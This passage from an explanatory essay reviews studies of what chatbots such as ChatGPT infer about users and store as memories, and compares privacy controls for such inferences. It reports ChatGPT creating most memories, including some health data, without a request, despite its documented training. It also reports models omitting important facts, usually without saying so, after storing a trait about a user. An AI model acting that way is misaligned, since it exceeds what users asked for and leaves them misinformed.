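Participants were uncomfortable with 22 inferences they considered inaccurate (misattribution) and 15 they considered accurate (exposure). These were roughly two-thirds of the about 34 inferences they rated inaccurate, compared with 9% of the about 166 they rated accurate.

Some errors came from text that was not about the user, as when the tool took a detail from a job description a participant had pasted in and treated it as a fact about them. In another case, the tool treated a single request as a habit. Other inferences were correct but unwelcome, including one about legal records related to a participant's gender identity and another about unpublished research.

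Participants were least comfortable with inferences they found both intrusive and surprising, which Monteiro and colleagues call the "creepy corner". The 23 inferences in this group had an average comfort rating of 1.74, compared with 3.17 for the 12 that were intrusive but not surprising and 4.82 for the 82 that scored lowest on both intrusiveness and surprise. When the tool inferred that one participant might be socially isolated, she said, "Oh, my God, it knows." She did not dispute the inference, but she had not expected the tool to make it from her earlier conversations.

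A company could avoid such reactions by hiding its inferences. It would still know as much about its users, who would have no chance to object.

These 18 people cannot represent users in general. All were in the United States, most were fairly young, and 15 used language models every day. They rated their familiarity with AI at 4.3 out of 5 on average. They were also willing to upload their chat histories for a study, which people with stronger objections may have refused to do. The tool's inferences show what a company could infer from chats, but not whether OpenAI makes such inferences.

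### Can people foresee what their words reveal?

People are poor at guessing what a language model can infer, so surprise seems to be common. In *Beyond PII*, Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) showed 240 American adults short artificial comments, each of which allowed a model to infer one of eight attributes, such as age, income or occupation. Participants rated how likely the model was to infer each attribute.

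They recognized the right attribute 48% of the time, compared with 40% for someone who picked answers at random. They did best on location, at 67%, and worst on occupation, at 21%. Each participant saw four comments, and 14% of them missed the right attribute every time. Random answers would do almost the same:

P(missing all four) = 0.6⁴ = 0.13

The researchers then told participants which attribute the model had inferred and asked them to rewrite the comment to hide it without changing the meaning. Only 28% of their rewrites worked. ChatGPT succeeded 50% of the time with a simple instruction. Rescriber, a tool that removes identifying details, succeeded 24% of the time when it inserted placeholders and 12% when it used more general words. Rescriber's rates exclude comments in which it found nothing to remove. Counting those as failures lowers the rates to about 19% and 9%.

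A rewrite hid personal information only if it removed the clue that revealed it. One comment began "MBA felt right" and later mentioned career benefits. Replacing "MBA" with "my degree" hid the qualification, but deleting the reference to a career did not. In a sample of 124 rewrites, paraphrasing was the most common approach and worked 37% of the time, while using more general terms worked 67% of the time. Both rates are probably too high for all rewrites, because the researchers tried to sample equal numbers of successes and failures. The comparison still suggests that changing the details works better than changing the phrasing.

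Participants were protecting the secrets of invented strangers, and they might have tried harder to protect their own. But they had an easier task than real users, who don't know which attribute to hide and may have years of messages to check. Rewriting also doesn't hide when someone typed or how long they paused.

### What ChatGPT stored without a request

Users also have little say in what a chatbot remembers. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Das and colleagues, 2026) analyzed the ChatGPT histories of 80 volunteers, 65 of whom had stored memories, which are short notes that ChatGPT can use in later chats. Only 84 of the 2,050 memories followed a message with words such as "remember" or "save". ChatGPT created the other 96% without a detected request.

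A keyword search can miss requests such as "from now on, call me Sam". However, in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, Zaman and Hoque (2026) got nearly the same result, 95%, with a search that allowed for typos and covered several languages. They examined 7,051 memories from 766 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan.

In the first study, 52% of the memories contained psychological information. Most of these recorded desires, a category that included ordinary preferences and goals, so they were less intimate than the figure suggests. Emotions appeared in about 7% of all memories, although Dash and colleagues found at least one such memory for 30 of the 65 people. One memory recorded that a user had been "feeling lonely at times".

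About 7% of the memories contained special category data, mostly about health, even though OpenAI said in its documentation that it had trained ChatGPT not to store sensitive information unless asked. The figure is a rough estimate, because GPT-4o labeled the memories and agreed with human reviewers only 74% of the time on questions of personal data.

Most of ChatGPT's memories repeated what users had said. GPT-4o compared the memories with users' full histories and rated 77% as stated or paraphrased, 14% as logical inferences and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported. In one weakly supported case, a user asked for bands like Nirvana and ChatGPT stored "User likes Nirvana." Dash and colleagues also describe 84% of the memories as directly grounded in users' text, but 84% is the average share of a memory's words found anywhere in the user's messages, which is a weaker test.

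The main objection to most of these memories is therefore that ChatGPT kept the information, not that it guessed it. Zaman and Hoque argue that ChatGPT also turns passing symptoms into lasting traits, as in a note that a user "experiences a persistent dry cough". Their examples show that this can happen, but their counts do not show that it is typical, since symptoms made up 16% of the health disclosures in the chats and only 4% of those in the memories.

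*Remembered as Brief* (Cahyono, 2026) tested how a stored trait affects five language models' later answers on unrelated topics. In one chat, a simulated user mentioned getting anxious and being hopeless with numbers and forms. One model noted that the user "gets anxious easily". When the models later answered questions about everyday decisions, they left out an important fact 3 to 14 percentage points more often than with neutral memory. Most of the answers that left out a fact gave no sign that anything was missing.

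Part of the increase came from having any earlier chat at all. When Cahyono used the same chat without the remark as the baseline, only one model showed a clear increase, of 8 points. Still, a user affected by such a note could hardly tell from the answers and would need to see the note itself.

That has become harder in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Dreaming* announced in June 2026 that a background process would combine information from many chats, without relying on users' requests, and show users a summary. According to Zaman and Hoque, by September the summary had replaced the list of individual memories as the default, and exported data no longer seemed to include those memories. Researchers would therefore struggle to repeat either study on the new system.

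### Matching controls to harms

The table compares six controls by the harm each mainly addresses and whether each would work on a score with no stated meaning, such as "segment 14".

| Control | Main harm addressed | Does it work on an unnamed score? |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting less | Exposure and exploitation | Yes |
| Blocking an inference | Exposure | Only if the company tests what the score reveals |
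| Showing the evidence | Misattribution | Partly |
| Correction | Misattribution | Rarely, because it needs a readable statement |
| Expiry | Exposure and outdated inferences | Yes, if the underlying records expire too |
| Limits on recipients and purposes | Exposure and exploitation | Yes |

A store that never records shoppers' pauses cannot use them to choose its offers, whether it labels its variables as behavior or as mental states. Companies have to do most of the work of limiting collection, because users are poor at spotting revealing details. For instance, ChatGPT's temporary chats do not create memories, but users have to realize in advance that a conversation will be sensitive. Collecting less data does not reliably prevent misattribution, because a company may make worse guesses from the data it still has.

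Blocking an inference is easiest when the system writes its conclusions in words. Zaman and Hoque propose letting users allow memories about, say, writing style while blocking those about health. A filter could search written notes for health terms, but it would let "segment 14" through even if most customers in that segment were pregnant. To detect this, the store would have to ask some customers whether they were pregnant and compare their answers with their scores, and so collect the information it wanted to avoid. Blocking whole categories would also remove inferences that some users welcome, since the ratings varied so much within categories.

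Dash and colleagues tried to block inferences by rewording messages before they reach the chatbot. Their system changes "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" into a general question about strategies for quitting. They report that more than 94% of the reworded messages no longer attributed sensitive information to the user. The protection may be weaker in practice, since a model that treats questions as being about the user's own life could still infer that the user smokes cannabis.

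Showing people the evidence behind an inference helps them judge whether it is fair. Participants in the study by Monteiro and colleagues used the source messages to tell whether the tool had misread something or made it up. Seeing the evidence might also make an inference less creepy, but the researchers did not test this. ChatGPT can list sources below an answer, although OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* warns that the list may not include everything that shaped it. For "segment 14", the store could show the shopper the three abandoned baskets that raised her score. She might notice that her partner had filled one of them, but she would still not know that the store treats people in this segment as short of money.

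Users can correct only statements that can be judged true or false. Correction could fix the 22 uncomfortable inferences that participants considered wrong, but it would not help with the 15 they considered correct. It can also require users to disclose more, because a shopper who disputes "low income" may have to reveal what she earns. ChatGPT users can correct the memory summary, but the summary omits some of the information the system can use. They can also select "Don't mention this again", which makes ChatGPT less likely to bring something up but does not delete the source.

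Expiry suits inferences that were true only for a while, and it works whether they are stored as numbers or sentences. But if the store deletes the score and keeps the clicks, it can calculate the score again. Similarly, turning off ChatGPT's memory leaves past chats in place, and OpenAI says ChatGPT may create new memories from them if the user turns memory back on. Updating a memory is also different from letting it expire. In an example from OpenAI, a note about a planned trip to Singapore becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026", so a record of the trip remains.

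Limits on who receives a score and what it is used for address the largest difference in the participants' ratings, and they apply regardless of what the score means. The store could promise, for example, never to give "segment 14" to lenders. Limiting recipients is not enough, because a platform such as a chatbot with advertising can use an inference to choose ads without showing it to the advertiser. The permitted purposes also have to be specific, because "recommending products" would cover even the program that shows late-night visitors the $60 skin cream set.

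One participant wanted OpenAI to ask every time before sharing an inference with a third party. Monteiro and colleagues warn that constant requests for permission could overwhelm people. It would take less effort if outside sharing were blocked by default and users could allow it for particular companies. Users could not check whether the store kept to its limits, but an auditor could test this by changing only the score on a test account and seeing whether the offers changed.
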